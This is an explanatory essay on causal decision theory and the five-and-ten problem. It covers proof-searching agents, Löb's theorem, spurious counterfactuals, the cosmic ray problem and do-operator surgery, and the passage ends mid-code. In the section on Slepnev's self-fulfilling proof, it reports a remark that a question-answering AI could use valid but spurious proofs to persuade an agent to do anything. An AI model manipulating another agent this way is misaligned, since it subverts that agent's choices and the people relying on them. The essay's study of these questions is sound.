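# Causal decision theory and the five-and-ten problem: evaluating an action by forcing it

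## Writing the choice down: two bills, one program and a causal graph

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. Two versions dominate the philosophical literature. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) picks the act that would lead to the best result, on average, if she performed it. A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) picks the act she would be most pleased to learn she had performed. In most everyday choices both theories pick out the same act, and there is no need to ask exactly what "if she performed it" means. The five-and-ten problem is about as simple as a choice can get, but the meaning of that "if" still causes difficulty.

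A $5 bill and a $10 bill lie on a table. An agent can take one of them and cares only about how much money it ends up with, so it should take the $10. The agent is a computer program with an exact description of its own source code, the fixed instructions that determine what it does in each situation. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, uses the example to show that an agent that can work out its own behaviour has a hard time reasoning about what would happen if it behaved differently. *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013), a short note for a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the problem earlier, building on work by Vladimir Slepnev and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

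### The problem as two programs

Demski and Garrabrant write the situation as a pair of programs. The universe, U, runs the agent and returns the agent's answer in dollars:

```
U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5
```

The agent, A, looks like this in outline:

```
A():
    find x, the value of U() if A() returns 5
    find y, the value of U() if A() returns 10
    if x > y, return 5
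    otherwise, return 10
```

All the difficulty sits in the first two lines of A, which leave open how the agent is to find x and y.

A mentions itself. A programmer can avoid an infinite regress here by writing the program as a template with a gap in it, plus an instruction to fill the gap with a copy of the template. Following the instruction produces the program's own complete text. Programmers call this quining, and a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows that a program can always obtain its own description in this way. Having the text doesn't mean knowing what the program returns, just as someone can write down a long sum without knowing the answer.

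The answer still exists, because a program without randomness has exactly one output on a given input. If A returns 10 on that input, "A returns 5" is false in the way that a wrong sum is false, and nothing outside the program could have made it true. Fallenstein makes this exact by treating each action as a sentence of arithmetic, which says that the program halts and returns that action. If the agent takes the $10, the sentence for 10 is provable, and so is the negation of the sentence for 5. One of the two "find" lines in the outline therefore starts from a contradiction. The agent can't skip that line, because it needs both numbers to tell which is bigger.

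Most methods for choosing well don't face this difficulty, because they treat the world as a function of the action. They compute the result of putting in 5 and the result of putting in 10, then keep the better action. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to someone playing a video game, who sits outside the game and can try any button. U, however, takes no input, and the agent's choice is part of what happens inside it.

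The trouble arises specifically because the agent compares actions. Fallenstein observes that an agent content with any act that gets it at least $7 would only have to prove something about the act it takes. An agent that wants the most money also has to work out how much it would get by taking the other bill.

### The output and the physical act

"What the agent does" can mean two things, and much of the later argument depends on distinguishing them. The program's *output* is what the source code returns when run, a mathematical fact with no date or location. The *physical act* is what the agent's hardware does at one place and time, such as a robot arm closing on a bill in a certain room on a Tuesday afternoon. Normally the act matches the output, but if a motor jams, the arm may take the $5 even though the code returns 10.

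The same output can also appear in several places. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Both show 7336, but neither causes the other to do so. Rewiring one calculator's display to show 7000 has no effect on the other calculator, and nobody can change the sum itself this way.

If the code returns 10, then "the code returns 5" is a contradiction, but "the arm picks up the $5" only describes an event that doesn't happen. Causal decision theorists evaluate the arm's movement rather than the code's output.

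### What "if I take it" can mean

An agent that is unsure what an act will lead to can weigh the possible results by how likely they are. Write V(o) for the value the agent places on an outcome o. The *expected utility* of an act a is then

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × V(o)

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. The agent works this out for each act and picks the act with the highest total.

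The probability has to include "if a" because each act needs its own probabilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student argues that studying is wasted effort whether or not he is going to pass, so he may as well not study. He has forgotten that studying changes his chance of passing. In the version in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, the student is 90% confident that she will pass if she studies and 20% confident that she will pass if she doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares leave the "if" undefined in their general formula because the competing theories agree about everything else in it. At least three ways of defining the "if" matter for the two bills.

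A logician might write "If I take the $10, I get $10" as the implication "A() = 10 → U() = 10", which is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. This form is attractive for a program because it can search for proofs of such sentences using only its own code and the universe's. But an implication with a false first half is true whatever follows the arrow, which makes it a poor way to reason about the bill one doesn't take.

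Evidential decision theorists use conditional probability:

P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a)

Here the agent supposes it has learnt that it does a, and adjusts its other beliefs to match. This works for the student, but an agent that is already certain it won't do a has P(a) = 0, so the formula requires dividing by zero.

The causal reading is *intervention*, written P(o | do(a)). Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, explains how it differs from conditioning. P(o | a) is the probability of o given that a happens, and P(o | do(a)) is its probability given that someone *makes* a happen, cutting a off from its usual causes. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, someone can pick up either $1 or $100. If we condition on a sensible person taking the $1, we would guess that she had a good reason, perhaps a strange man nearby who was paying $1,000 for $1 bills. If we intervene,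 we keep the situation as it is, with no strange man, and imagine her hand going to the $1 instead, so she ends up with $99 less than if she had taken the $100.

### Causal graphs and the do operator

Working out the effect of an intervention requires a record of what affects what, such as a *causal graph*. Each node stands for a variable, an arrow means that the first variable directly affects the second, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Each variable also has a rule that gives the probability of its values given the values of its direct causes. *Probabilistic Causal Models* defines such a network as causal if these probabilities are the same whether one observes the values of the direct causes or sets them by intervention.

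The usual illustration comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and involves a lawn. The season affects whether it rains and also whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler each affect whether the grass is wet, and wet grass is slippery. The probability of any complete state of affairs is a product with one factor for each variable:

P(season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | sprinkler, rain) × P(slippery | wet)

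Suppose the sprinkler mostly runs in the dry months. A neighbour who sees it running can infer that this is probably a dry month, so rain is less likely than she thought. Now suppose she switches it on herself. The grass still gets wet, but the running sprinkler is no longer evidence about the season, because the season didn't affect whether it was on.

The *do operator* is the rule for the case in which she switches it on. To compute do(sprinkler = on), delete the factor P(sprinkler | season), put "on" wherever the sprinkler appears in the remaining factors, and leave the rest alone:

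P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | sprinkler = on, rain) × P(slippery | wet)

On the graph, this means removing every arrow that points into the sprinkler, which Gutmann (2025) calls graph surgery. The arrows pointing out of it stay, and we follow them to recompute the probabilities of wet grass and then slipperiness. The season and the rain are not downstream of the sprinkler, so their probabilities don't change.

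In this form, CDT is the expected-utility formula with P(o | do(a)) in place of P(o if a), where a is a value of the physical act. The imagined situation resulting from the surgery is a *causal counterfactual*. The surgery takes place only in the agent's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares liken such imagined situations to notes on scratch paper, which the agent makes from its beliefs to compare its options. For the program at the table, the source code is a cause of the act, so it lies upstream and stays the same while the agent imagines its arm reaching for one bill and then the other.

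### Newcomb's problem and the origin of the theory

CDT is older than the five-and-ten problem. Philosophers developed it in response to a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced the puzzle to the philosophical literature. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this, and the contents of the boxes are now fixed.

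| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor need not be infallible, and Yudkowsky and Soares give her a 99% success record. Nozick also stipulated that the opaque box stays empty if the predictor expects the agent to choose by some random event, which rules out an obvious way to evade the prediction. That rule appears in his restatement of the puzzle for Gardner in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 column in *Scientific American*. The column also includes a count of the first 148 letters from readers who had tried to resolve the paradox: 89 favoured taking only the opaque box, 37 favoured taking both, and most of the rest considered the set-up impossible or inconsistent.

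It is hard to see how anyone could forecast a human's choice so well, but a program's choice is easy to forecast because anyone with the source code can run it in advance. Problems in which the world contains copies or predictions of the agent's choice are called *Newcomblike*. The plain five-and-ten problem isn't one of them, because U pays out on the agent's choice and nothing else in the problem depends on that choice.

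Nozick presented the puzzle as a clash between two principles that had seemed equally safe. One favours two-boxing, which is $1,000 better in every column of the table, whatever the forecast was. The other, expected utility with conditional probabilities, favours one-boxing, because one-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested a way to reconcile them: replace the probability of the forecast *given* the act with the probability that the forecast *would have been* such-and-such if one were to perform the act. The act doesn't influence a forecast that already exists, so this probability is the same for both acts, and expected utility now favours two-boxing as well. Gibbard and Harper (1978) developed the idea in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* and separated causal from evidential expected utility. Lewis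 followed in 1981 with a version in which the agent averages over hypotheses about how the things she cares about do and don't depend causally on what she does now. The graphs came later, after Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour argued in 1994 that CDT should be understood in terms of interventions, as Hitchcock recounts in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*. Pearl developed the same approach. The formulations make different assumptions about causation, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy they give the same advice where their background assumptions hold. The graph version has the practical advantage that one can calculate with it step by step.

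Stalnaker's "would have been" has two senses in ordinary English. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow asks the reader to imagine having taken both boxes from a perfect predictor and walked away with $1,000. It sounds right to say "if you had one-boxed, the predictor would have foreseen it, and you would have got the million", but also "if you had one-boxed, the opaque box would still have been empty, and you would have got nothing". Gallow explains that causal decision theorists need the second sense, which holds fixed everything except the choice and what the choice influences. The do operator uses this sense. It changes the physical act but not the forecast, because the forecast is not downstream of the act.

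## First attempt: reasoning from "if I take the $10"

The obvious way for the agent to find x and y is to suppose that it takes one of the bills and work out what follows, but what it knows about itself can lead it to a false conclusion. The wiki entry *5-and-10* on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work first appeared, gives an informal version of the problem. The agent supposes that it takes the $5. It knows that it always takes the larger sum, so it concludes that $5 must be more than $10, and it takes the $5.

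Gary Drescher, who wrote *Good and Real*, described a numerical version in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). An agent can choose act A1, which is worth 1, A2, which is worth 2, and so on. After working out that A7 is worth 7, the agent considers A6. It reasons that if it chose A6, then A6 would have to be worth at least 7, because it always chooses the best act it knows of. But A6 is worth 6, so the agent has to set aside something it knows to avoid a contradiction. If it sets aside the value of A6, it concludes that A6 is worth at least 7, but it gets the correct value if it instead sets aside the fact that it always chooses the best act. Drescher thought that the rival decision theories differ in which facts they set aside. Yudkowsky's post made the related point that the probabilities in the expected-utility formula should come from a counterfactual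 about the act, not from an ordinary update on the news that the agent chose it.

### An agent that searches for proofs

A program needs a definite rule for reasoning from "if I take this bill", and logical implication seems to provide one. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, described an agent that has its own source code and the world's. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of sentences of the form "if the agent returns this act, the world returns this much money". Then it returns the act with the largest sum. Slepnev wrote Newcomb's problem as a short program and pointed out that it is easy to prove from the program that taking both boxes yields $1,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000. The agent therefore takes one box.

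Most of the sentences this agent proves have a false "if", and anything follows from a false statement. Slepnev argued that this does no harm. Suppose the agent proved that it would get a billion dollars if it took some act that doesn't actually pay that much. It would then take the act, which would make the "if" true, but it wouldn't get the billion, so the sentence it proved would be false. If the agent's proof system is *sound*, meaning that it proves only truths, the agent can't find such a proof before it acts.

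This rules out estimates that are too high, but not estimates that are too low. If the agent proves that taking the $10 bill pays nothing, it leaves the bill alone, so the "if" stays false and the implication stays true. A commenter on Slepnev's post noticed a similar danger in a version of the agent that uses probabilities. In the commenter's example, act 1 pays 1,000 and act 2 pays 5. An agent that is 99% sure that act 1 pays 1 and act 2 pays 5 will choose act 2, and both implications it believed will turn out to be true.

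LessWrong's *Spurious Counterfactuals* uses the term "spurious counterfactuals" for evaluations that are too low and that an agent can prove only because they are self-fulfilling. So a *spurious counterfactual* is a false verdict on an untaken action that the agent can derive only because it doesn't take the action. A *spurious proof* is a proof of such a verdict.

Demski and Garrabrant show how this happens with the two bills. They fill in the outline of A as follows, leaving U as before:

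```
A():
    until time runs out, try to prove each sentence that combines
        [A() = 5 → U() = x] with [A() = 10 → U() = y]
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if a proof turns up with x > y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

The search covers nine possible sentences, each of which gives a payoff for both bills. In three of them, the $5 bill pays more than the $10 bill, and the agent returns 5 if it finds a proof of any of these three. Otherwise, the last line makes it return 10. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though U actually pays 5 for returning 5 and 10 for returning 10.

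### Löb's theorem

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, about what a proof system can prove about its own proofs. Take a system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Write □P for "the system proves P". This is itself a sentence of arithmetic, because a proof is a finite string of symbols and a number can encode it. Löb's theorem is

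□(□P → P) → □P

In words, if the system can prove that a proof of P would imply the truth of P, then it can prove P.

By Löb's theorem, the system can prove □P → P only if it also proves P. For example, if it could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it could prove that 0 = 1. This may be surprising, because anyone who trusts the system believes that whatever it proves is true, and so accepts □P → P for every P, including the false ones.

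The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself, built much like a program that contains its own text. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". If the system proves L, it also proves that L is provable, because it can check the proof, and so it proves P. The system can carry out this argument itself, so it proves that if L is provable, then P is provable. Now suppose it also proves □P → P. Then it proves that if L is provable, then P. This is equivalent to L, so the system proves L, and therefore P.

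The forum post *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* illustrates the theorem with an agent that can either drink coffee, which is worth 1, or die, which is worth −100. The agent follows this rule: if it can prove that it will die, it dies, and otherwise it drinks the coffee. By Löb's theorem, this rule guarantees that such a proof exists, so the agent dies. The rule is bad because being able to prove that you will do something is no reason to do it. The agent with the two bills follows the same kind of rule, though this is harder to see.

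### Deriving the spurious proof

Let P be the sentence "if A returns 5, U returns 5, and if A returns 10, U returns 0". Using only the two programs and the rules of logic, the agent can derive the following:

1. A() = 5 → U() = 5. This comes from reading U.
2. A() = 5 → (A() = 10 → U() = 0). If A returns 5, then "A returns 10" is false, and a false statement implies anything.
3. A() = 5 → P. This combines lines 1 and 2.
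4. □P → A() = 5. This comes from reading A: if P has a proof, the search finds it, 5 is greater than 0, and A returns 5.
5. □P → P. This combines lines 4 and 3.
6. P. This follows from line 5 by Löb's theorem.

The agent has now proved P, so it returns 5.

The last step is the surprising one. The first five lines establish only that if P is provable, then P is true, not that P is true or that the agent takes the $5. Löb's theorem turns that conditional into a proof of P.

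P is true, so the logic hasn't failed. The first half of P is true because A and U both return 5, and the second half is true because its "if" is false. The agent can also prove the sensible sentence A() = 10 → U() = 10 from the code of U. The two sentences about the $10 don't conflict, because together they imply that A doesn't return 10, which is true. The mistake is to use an implication with a false "if" to estimate what the $10 would have paid. A longer search doesn't correct this, since it only makes the agent more certain to find the proof.

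In the comments on Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012), a reader objected that spurious proofs can't affect the decision, because the agent always has a correct estimate for the act it returns. That estimate is correct, but the agent chose the act by comparing it with another. Slepnev replied that an agent could prove that one act yields 5 and, spuriously, that the other yields 0. It would then return the act that yields 5, which would make the spurious sentence true.

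Line 4 is easier to attack. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, another forum post, objects that P could be provable without being the first proof the agent finds. An agent that stops at the first informative proof might find one that favours the $10, and it can't assume that it won't. The objection doesn't apply to the agent above, which returns 5 if it finds a proof with x > y and ignores every other proof. But this agent treats the two bills differently, and the post also objects that it isn't strange for an agent to do badly if its programmer told it to look for a proof in favour of the $5. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" here, and they then consider an agent that treats the bills alike.

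Line 4 also requires the search to be long enough. Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but A eventually stops searching. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of the theorem for systems with limited memory and processing speed. So a limit on the search doesn't by itself protect an agent from this kind of argument.

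### Slepnev's self-fulfilling proof

Slepnev credits Fallenstein with being the first to point out that spurious proofs are a problem for agents like his. Two other forum members asked for a formal version, and Slepnev supplied one in March 2012, in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (updateless decision theory). The agent there receives a proof from outside instead of searching for one itself, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid.

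The world pays 5 if the agent returns 1, and 10 if it returns anything else. The agent accepts a proof as a reason to return an act if the proof shows that the act yields some amount and that not doing it would yield no more. Slepnev first tried giving the proof directly to the agent. This fails because the proof would have to mention the agent's response to that same proof, and no proof is long enough to contain itself. He therefore added a third program, Q, which produces the proof, so that the sentences in the proof can refer to Q by its code.

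Q searches all possible proofs for a proof of X, the sentence "if the agent returns 1, the world pays 5, and if it doesn't, the world pays at most 5". If X has a proof, Q finds it and gives it to the agent, which confirms that it is valid and returns 1. The first half of X is then true, and the second half is true because its condition is false. So a proof of X would make X true, and by Löb's theorem X has a proof. The agent therefore returns 1 and gets 5 when it could have had 10.

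The agent checks the proof correctly, but this doesn't help. Slepnev concluded that valid mathematical arguments can make such an agent choose any action. Vladimir Nesov, who had contributed to the theory behind the agent, commented that Q differs from an ordinary proof search only in that it ignores the natural proofs and keeps searching until it finds a spurious one. He added that an AI system that only answers questions could use such arguments to persuade an agent to do anything.

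### Settling for good enough

An agent that is content with at least $7 is safe from spurious proofs. Fallenstein notes that it works like an agent in a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, which takes an act only if it has proved that the act achieves a certain goal. To take the $5, the agent would first have to prove "if I take the $5, I get at least $7". But it would then take the $5 and get only $5, so the sentence would be false, and a sound proof system can't prove a false sentence. The agent can prove the corresponding sentence about the $10, which is true.

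But someone has to choose the target. If it is $4, either bill is good enough, and if it is $11, the agent has no reason to take either.

Realistic agents usually can't find the best possible act, let alone prove that it is the best, but they can still have this problem, because comparing two acts is enough. Fallenstein describes an agent that takes a fallback option unless it can prove, within a time limit, that some other act is worth more. If the fallback is the $10, the agent may prove "if I take the $5, I get 5" and "if I take the $10, I get 1". It then takes the $5, which makes the second sentence true because its "if" part is false. Demski and Garrabrant's agent also works this way, with the $10 as its fallback.

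### Search order and proof length

Suppose the agent treats the two bills alike. It looks for any proof of what taking each bill yields, starting with the shortest proofs, and takes the bill that yields more. This works for the original U. The proofs that taking the $5 yields 5 and taking the $10 yields 10 only require reading two lines of code, so they are very short and the agent finds them first.

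The advantage disappears when the world is more complicated. Slepnev suggests adding a long calculation to the part of the program that pays 10, without changing the payment. The natural proof then has to follow the whole calculation to show that the act pays 10. The spurious proof is about as long as before, because it only has to show that the agent won't take that branch. An agent that prefers shorter proofs may therefore find the spurious one first. If the long calculation ends by paying 0 instead of 10, the agent may even choose correctly because of a spurious proof.

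*A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes a case against the idea that the consequences of "the agent does this" with short proofs are the ones that would really have happened. If the agent returns 1, the world pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. If the agent returns anything else, the world pays 5. The agent returns 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that returning 1 pays 10. Such a proof would amount to Peano arithmetic proving its own consistency, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it can do only if it is inconsistent. So there is a short proof that if the agent returns 1, it gets 0. The agent returns 2 and gets 5. But Peano arithmetic is consistent, so it is natural to think that the agent would have got 10 by returning 1.

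Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, worked out exactly when the search order leads the agent to take the worse bill. For each act, his agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. He assumes that the agent can always find out whether a sentence is provable, and that it knows its own search order. This knowledge lets it go from "a proof exists" to "I will find that proof first". Without some such knowledge, the argument can't always work. If it did, the agent could use the same argument to prove that it takes the $10, and arithmetic would be inconsistent.

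Suppose the agent first tries a payoff of 5 for the $5 and a payoff of 0 for the $10. If it could prove that it won't take the $10, it could also prove "if I take the $10, I get 0". It would then record 5 for the $5 and 0 for the $10, and take the $5. So a proof that it won't take the $10 would make that statement true, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

Suppose that for each bill the agent starts with a payoff higher than any the world could pay. If it could prove that it won't take the $10, it would record this enormous payoff for the $10. It would then take some bill with an enormous recorded payoff, even though it had proved that it wouldn't take that bill. A sound proof system can't let this happen, so the agent records only the true payoffs and takes the $10. Benson-Tilsen proved that trying the highest payoffs first is the only order that guarantees the best result for agents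 of this type. The approach relies on the same fact as Slepnev's original argument, that if an estimate is too high, the agent takes the bill and the estimate turns out false. Benson-Tilsen likens it to "playing chicken with the universe", a rule under which the agent immediately does anything it proves it won't do.

### Acts with probability zero

An agent that uses conditional probabilities doesn't need to prove anything about the $10, but if it knows its own code, it runs into the division by zero. Demski and Garrabrant point out that standard probability theory gives probability 1 to every logical truth, including what a program returns. So if A returns 5, the agent has to give probability 0 to returning 10. Any probability conditional on returning 10 is then undefined, whereas with logical implication, every payoff followed from it. In either case, the agent has no usable estimate for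 the bill it doesn't take. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an evidential decision theorist who has to choose between $1 and $100 and is certain that she will take the $1. She can condition only on things that might happen, so she can't consider taking the $100, and she takes the $1.

Real agents don't know every logical truth, and a program can be uncertain about what it will return until it has finished running, but this uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, studied agents that get their probabilities from a *logical inductor*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It works like a market in which traders bet on the statements, and the prices serve as probabilities.

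Suppose one trader starts with most of the money. It offers accurate bets on what the agent gets if the agent takes the $5, and far too pessimistic bets on what the agent gets if it takes the $10. The agent goes by the prices and takes the $5. The bets about the $5 pay out correctly. The bets about the $10 are void because the agent didn't take it, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. The agent could repeat its choice indefinitely without learning anything that would correct the prices.

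Garrabrant's example is a worst case, because it assumes a hostile trader with enough money to set the prices. A reply to his post pointed out that an inductor which gives probability 1 to anything already proved would handle the plain five-and-ten problem. The difficulty remains when the agent can't prove what its acts would pay and has to generalise from experience, since it has no experience of acts it never takes.

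### The cosmic ray problem

Defenders of evidential decision theory can reply that nobody should be completely certain of what she will do. Even an agent who knows her own source code can't be sure that the hardware will run it correctly, since a cosmic ray might hit a circuit. If every act has at least a tiny probability, the division by zero disappears.

Yudkowsky and Soares devised the *cosmic ray problem* to show that this is not enough. An agent can take $1 or $100. With a very small probability, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she otherwise would have. If she learns this has happened, she needs a $1,000 hospital check-up.

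Suppose she believes that, left to herself, she always takes the $1. Then she can take the $100 only if a ray hits her. Conditional on taking the $100, she is certain to need the check-up, so she expects 100 − 1,000 = −$900. Conditional on taking the $1, no ray has hit her, and she expects $1. She therefore takes the $1. The comparison is the same whether the probability of a ray is one in a million or one in a trillion, because taking the $100 would still be conclusive evidence of a ray. She is also right about the loss, since on the rare occasions when she does take the $100, she loses $900.

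If she believes instead that she always takes the $100 when left to herself, the same arithmetic favours the $100:

| | She expects to choose the $1 | She expects to choose the $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional on taking the $1 | $1 | −$999 |
| Conditional on taking the $100 | −$900 | $100 |

Each expectation leads to a choice that confirms it. The formula doesn't specify which one to start with, although one of them costs her $99.

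Some kinds of uncertainty would help her. Write ε for the probability of a ray and δ for the probability that her own deliberation ends with the $100. Conditional on taking the $100, the probability that a ray was responsible is

ε(1 − δ) / [ε(1 − δ) + δ(1 − ε)]

If δ is 0, this probability is 1, however small ε is. The $100 becomes the better option once the probability falls below about 10%, which happens when δ is more than about nine times ε. So she does well if she is much less sure about her own reasoning than about her hardware. But an agent that knows its own code and can work out what it returns may have almost no doubt about the result of its reasoning, so its remaining doubt is about the hardware.

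Demski and Garrabrant also conclude that adding uncertainty makes the conditional probabilities well defined but not necessarily reasonable. They add that uncertainty about the world needn't remove a spurious proof. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still be misled by a spurious proof about that case. People can have absurd beliefs like this too. Someone who is sure she will take the $10 might think she would have to be blind to take the $5. Her belief is harmless because it discourages her from taking the worse bill, whereas the agent in the cosmic ray problem has an equally absurd belief that discourages it from taking the better one.

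A causal decision theorist in her position would take the $100 even if she had only ever done so when hit by a ray, because imagining her hand going to the $100 doesn't make a ray any more likely.

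## Second attempt: forcing the physical act

The agent that searches for proofs and the agent that uses conditional probabilities both ask what follows from their taking a bill, and what they know about themselves distorts the answer. A causal decision theorist instead asks what would happen if her arm moved to the bill, ignoring what would have caused the movement.

### The procedure, step by step

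The blog post *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* sets CDT out as a procedure that a program could follow mechanically. Given a causal graph, the agent does the following:

1. Find the variable that represents its physical act and the variable that represents its payoff.
2. Take one of the available acts, a. Cut every arrow that points into the act variable, and set the variable to a.
3. Follow the arrows that lead out of the act variable and recompute everything they reach. Leave all the other variables alone.
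4. Write down the expected payoff.
5. Go back to the original graph and repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of the other acts.
6. Choose the act with the highest expected payoff.

In the post's example, a fortune teller can reliably read people's destinies from their palms. Surgery costs $10 and gives anyone a palm that indicates a good destiny. A good destiny is worth $100, a bad one is worth $10, and the agent thinks each is equally likely. If it forces "surgery", the destiny variable stays at even odds, because surgery has no effect on destiny. The agent ends up with $90 or $0, which averages $45. If it forces "no surgery", it ends up with $100 or $10, which averages $55. So it declines surgery, even though people whose palms indicate a good destiny do live better on average.

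This kind of calculation is common. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call CDT the academic standard and say the same reasoning appears in statistics as "potential outcomes" and in the "decision networks" of many AI programs.

### The calculation for the two bills

The five-and-ten problem needs four variables in a row:

source code → output → physical act → payoff

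The code determines the output, the output normally determines which bill the arm picks up, and the payoff is the value of that bill. The probability of a complete state of affairs is therefore

P(code) × P(output | code) × P(act | output) × P(payoff | act)

To force the act to $10, the agent deletes the third factor and puts the $10 into the fourth:

P(code) × P(output | code) × P(payoff | act = 10)

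Write q for the probability the agent gives to its code returning 10. It adds up the two cases, one in which the code returns 10 and one in which it returns 5:

EU(do(act = 10)) = q × 10 + (1 − q) × 10 = 10

EU(do(act = 5)) = q × 5 + (1 − q) × 5 = 5

The q cancels out because the code and its output can affect the payoff only through the act, and the agent has cut that connection. So the agent values the two acts at $5 and $10 whatever it believes about its own choice, and it takes the $10.

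Suppose the agent is certain that it will take the $5, so q is 0 and conditional probability gives no value for the $10. The causal agent imagines that its code returns 5 but its arm picks up the $10, and then looks up what the $10 pays. It can do this because the last factor in the product is a rule with an entry for each bill, including any the agent never takes.

After this calculation, the agent takes the $10, so it was wrong to be certain that it would take the $5. In the cosmic ray problem, by contrast, an evidential agent's expectation led to a choice that confirmed it. Wolfgang Spohn noticed the general difficulty in 1977. As Yudkowsky and Soares report it, an evidential agent with sufficiently extreme beliefs about her own act might do anything, whatever she knows about the world.

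If q is strictly between 0 and 1, ordinary conditional probabilities also give $5 and $10. Yudkowsky and Soares show that CDT and EDT agree whenever everything correlated with the act, apart from the agent's own decision procedure, is an effect of the act. So in the plain problem, forcing the act makes a difference only for an agent that is certain of what it will do.

The method requires the agent to know the payoff rule from the start. With the two bills, it can read the rule from the code of U. More generally, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a causal agent as having a causal graph in addition to its probabilities, and they leave aside how it would build the graph from observation and experiment. An agent that had to learn the rule from experience and never took the $10 would have no payoff recorded for that action, so CDT doesn't by itself solve the problem that Garrabrant's pessimistic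 trader exploits.

### Deleting a fact before adding one

The agent can imagine taking the $10 without contradiction even though it is certain that its code returns 5, as a commenter on the forum post *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* explains. Suppose someone knows that a vase is broken and the floor is wet, and wonders whether the floor would be dry if the vase hadn't broken. If she just adds "the vase is not broken" to what she knows, her beliefs contradict each other, and ordinary logic lets her prove anything. In Pearl's approach, she deletes "the vase is broken", along with anything that implies it, before adding the new claim.

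The agent knows which code it runs, what that code returns, and that its arm does what the code returns. If the code returns 5, these facts rule out the arm's taking the $10, so the agent must drop one of them to suppose that it does. CDT drops the link between the output and the arm. The implication "if A returns 10, U returns 0", which misled the agent that searched for proofs, may still be true, but it no longer matters because the agent isn't supposing that A returns 10.

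Drescher similarly suggested that the rival theories differ in which facts they set aside. The commenter adds that several edits are often possible and may give different answers, and regards this as freedom for the designer. A philosopher who wants to know what would really have happened may find it less welcome. The logic requires the agent to delete something but doesn't specify what, so CDT's choice needs a separate justification.

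### Recomputing the cosmic ray problem

The graph for the cosmic ray problem has an arrow from the ray to the act and another from the ray to the payoff, because of the $1,000 check-up. As before, ε is the probability of a ray. When the agent forces her act, she cuts the first arrow and keeps the second:

EU(do(take $1)) = 1 − 1,000ε

EU(do(take $100)) = 100 − 1,000ε

If ε is one in a million, these come to $0.999 and $99.999. The difference is $99 whatever the value of ε and whichever bill she expects to take. She still counts the hospital bill, but weights it by the ordinary probability of a ray, which is the same for both acts.

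The evidential agent went wrong because her conditional probabilities included information about what could lead her to take the act. Cutting the incoming arrow removes this information. Soares and Fallenstein give the same explanation of the agent's error for an earlier version of the problem.

The forced situation is still strange. In the most probable case, no ray has hit the agent, her code has returned $1, and her hand takes the $100 for no reason. Nothing in her graph could produce this combination, but she doesn't need it to be likely, because she uses it only to find out what the $100 is worth to her.

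### Hard-wired stand-ins

An agent that reasons about programs can do something similar without a graph. *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* describes setting the act variable as replacing it with a function that ignores its input and always returns *a*. Two posts on LessWrong apply this idea to the agent that searches for proofs.

*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* proposes that the agent number its decisions with an internal counter. For each available act, the agent considers a copy of itself that differs only in immediately taking that act at the decision with the current number. If the agent can prove that one of these copies does best, it does what that copy does. The counter confines the change to a single decision. Without it, a copy hard-wired to take the $10 might make the same move in every later choice, and the agent would be evaluating all of those choices together.

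The other post, *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, rewrites Demski and Garrabrant's programs so that U takes an agent as its input. In simplified form:

```
StandIn(agent, situation, choice):
    return a new agent that
        returns choice in this situation
        and otherwise does what agent would do

U(actor):
    if actor returns 10, return 10
    if actor returns 5, return 5

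A():
    until time runs out, try to prove each sentence that combines
        [U(StandIn(A, now, 5)) = x] with [U(StandIn(A, now, 10)) = y]
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
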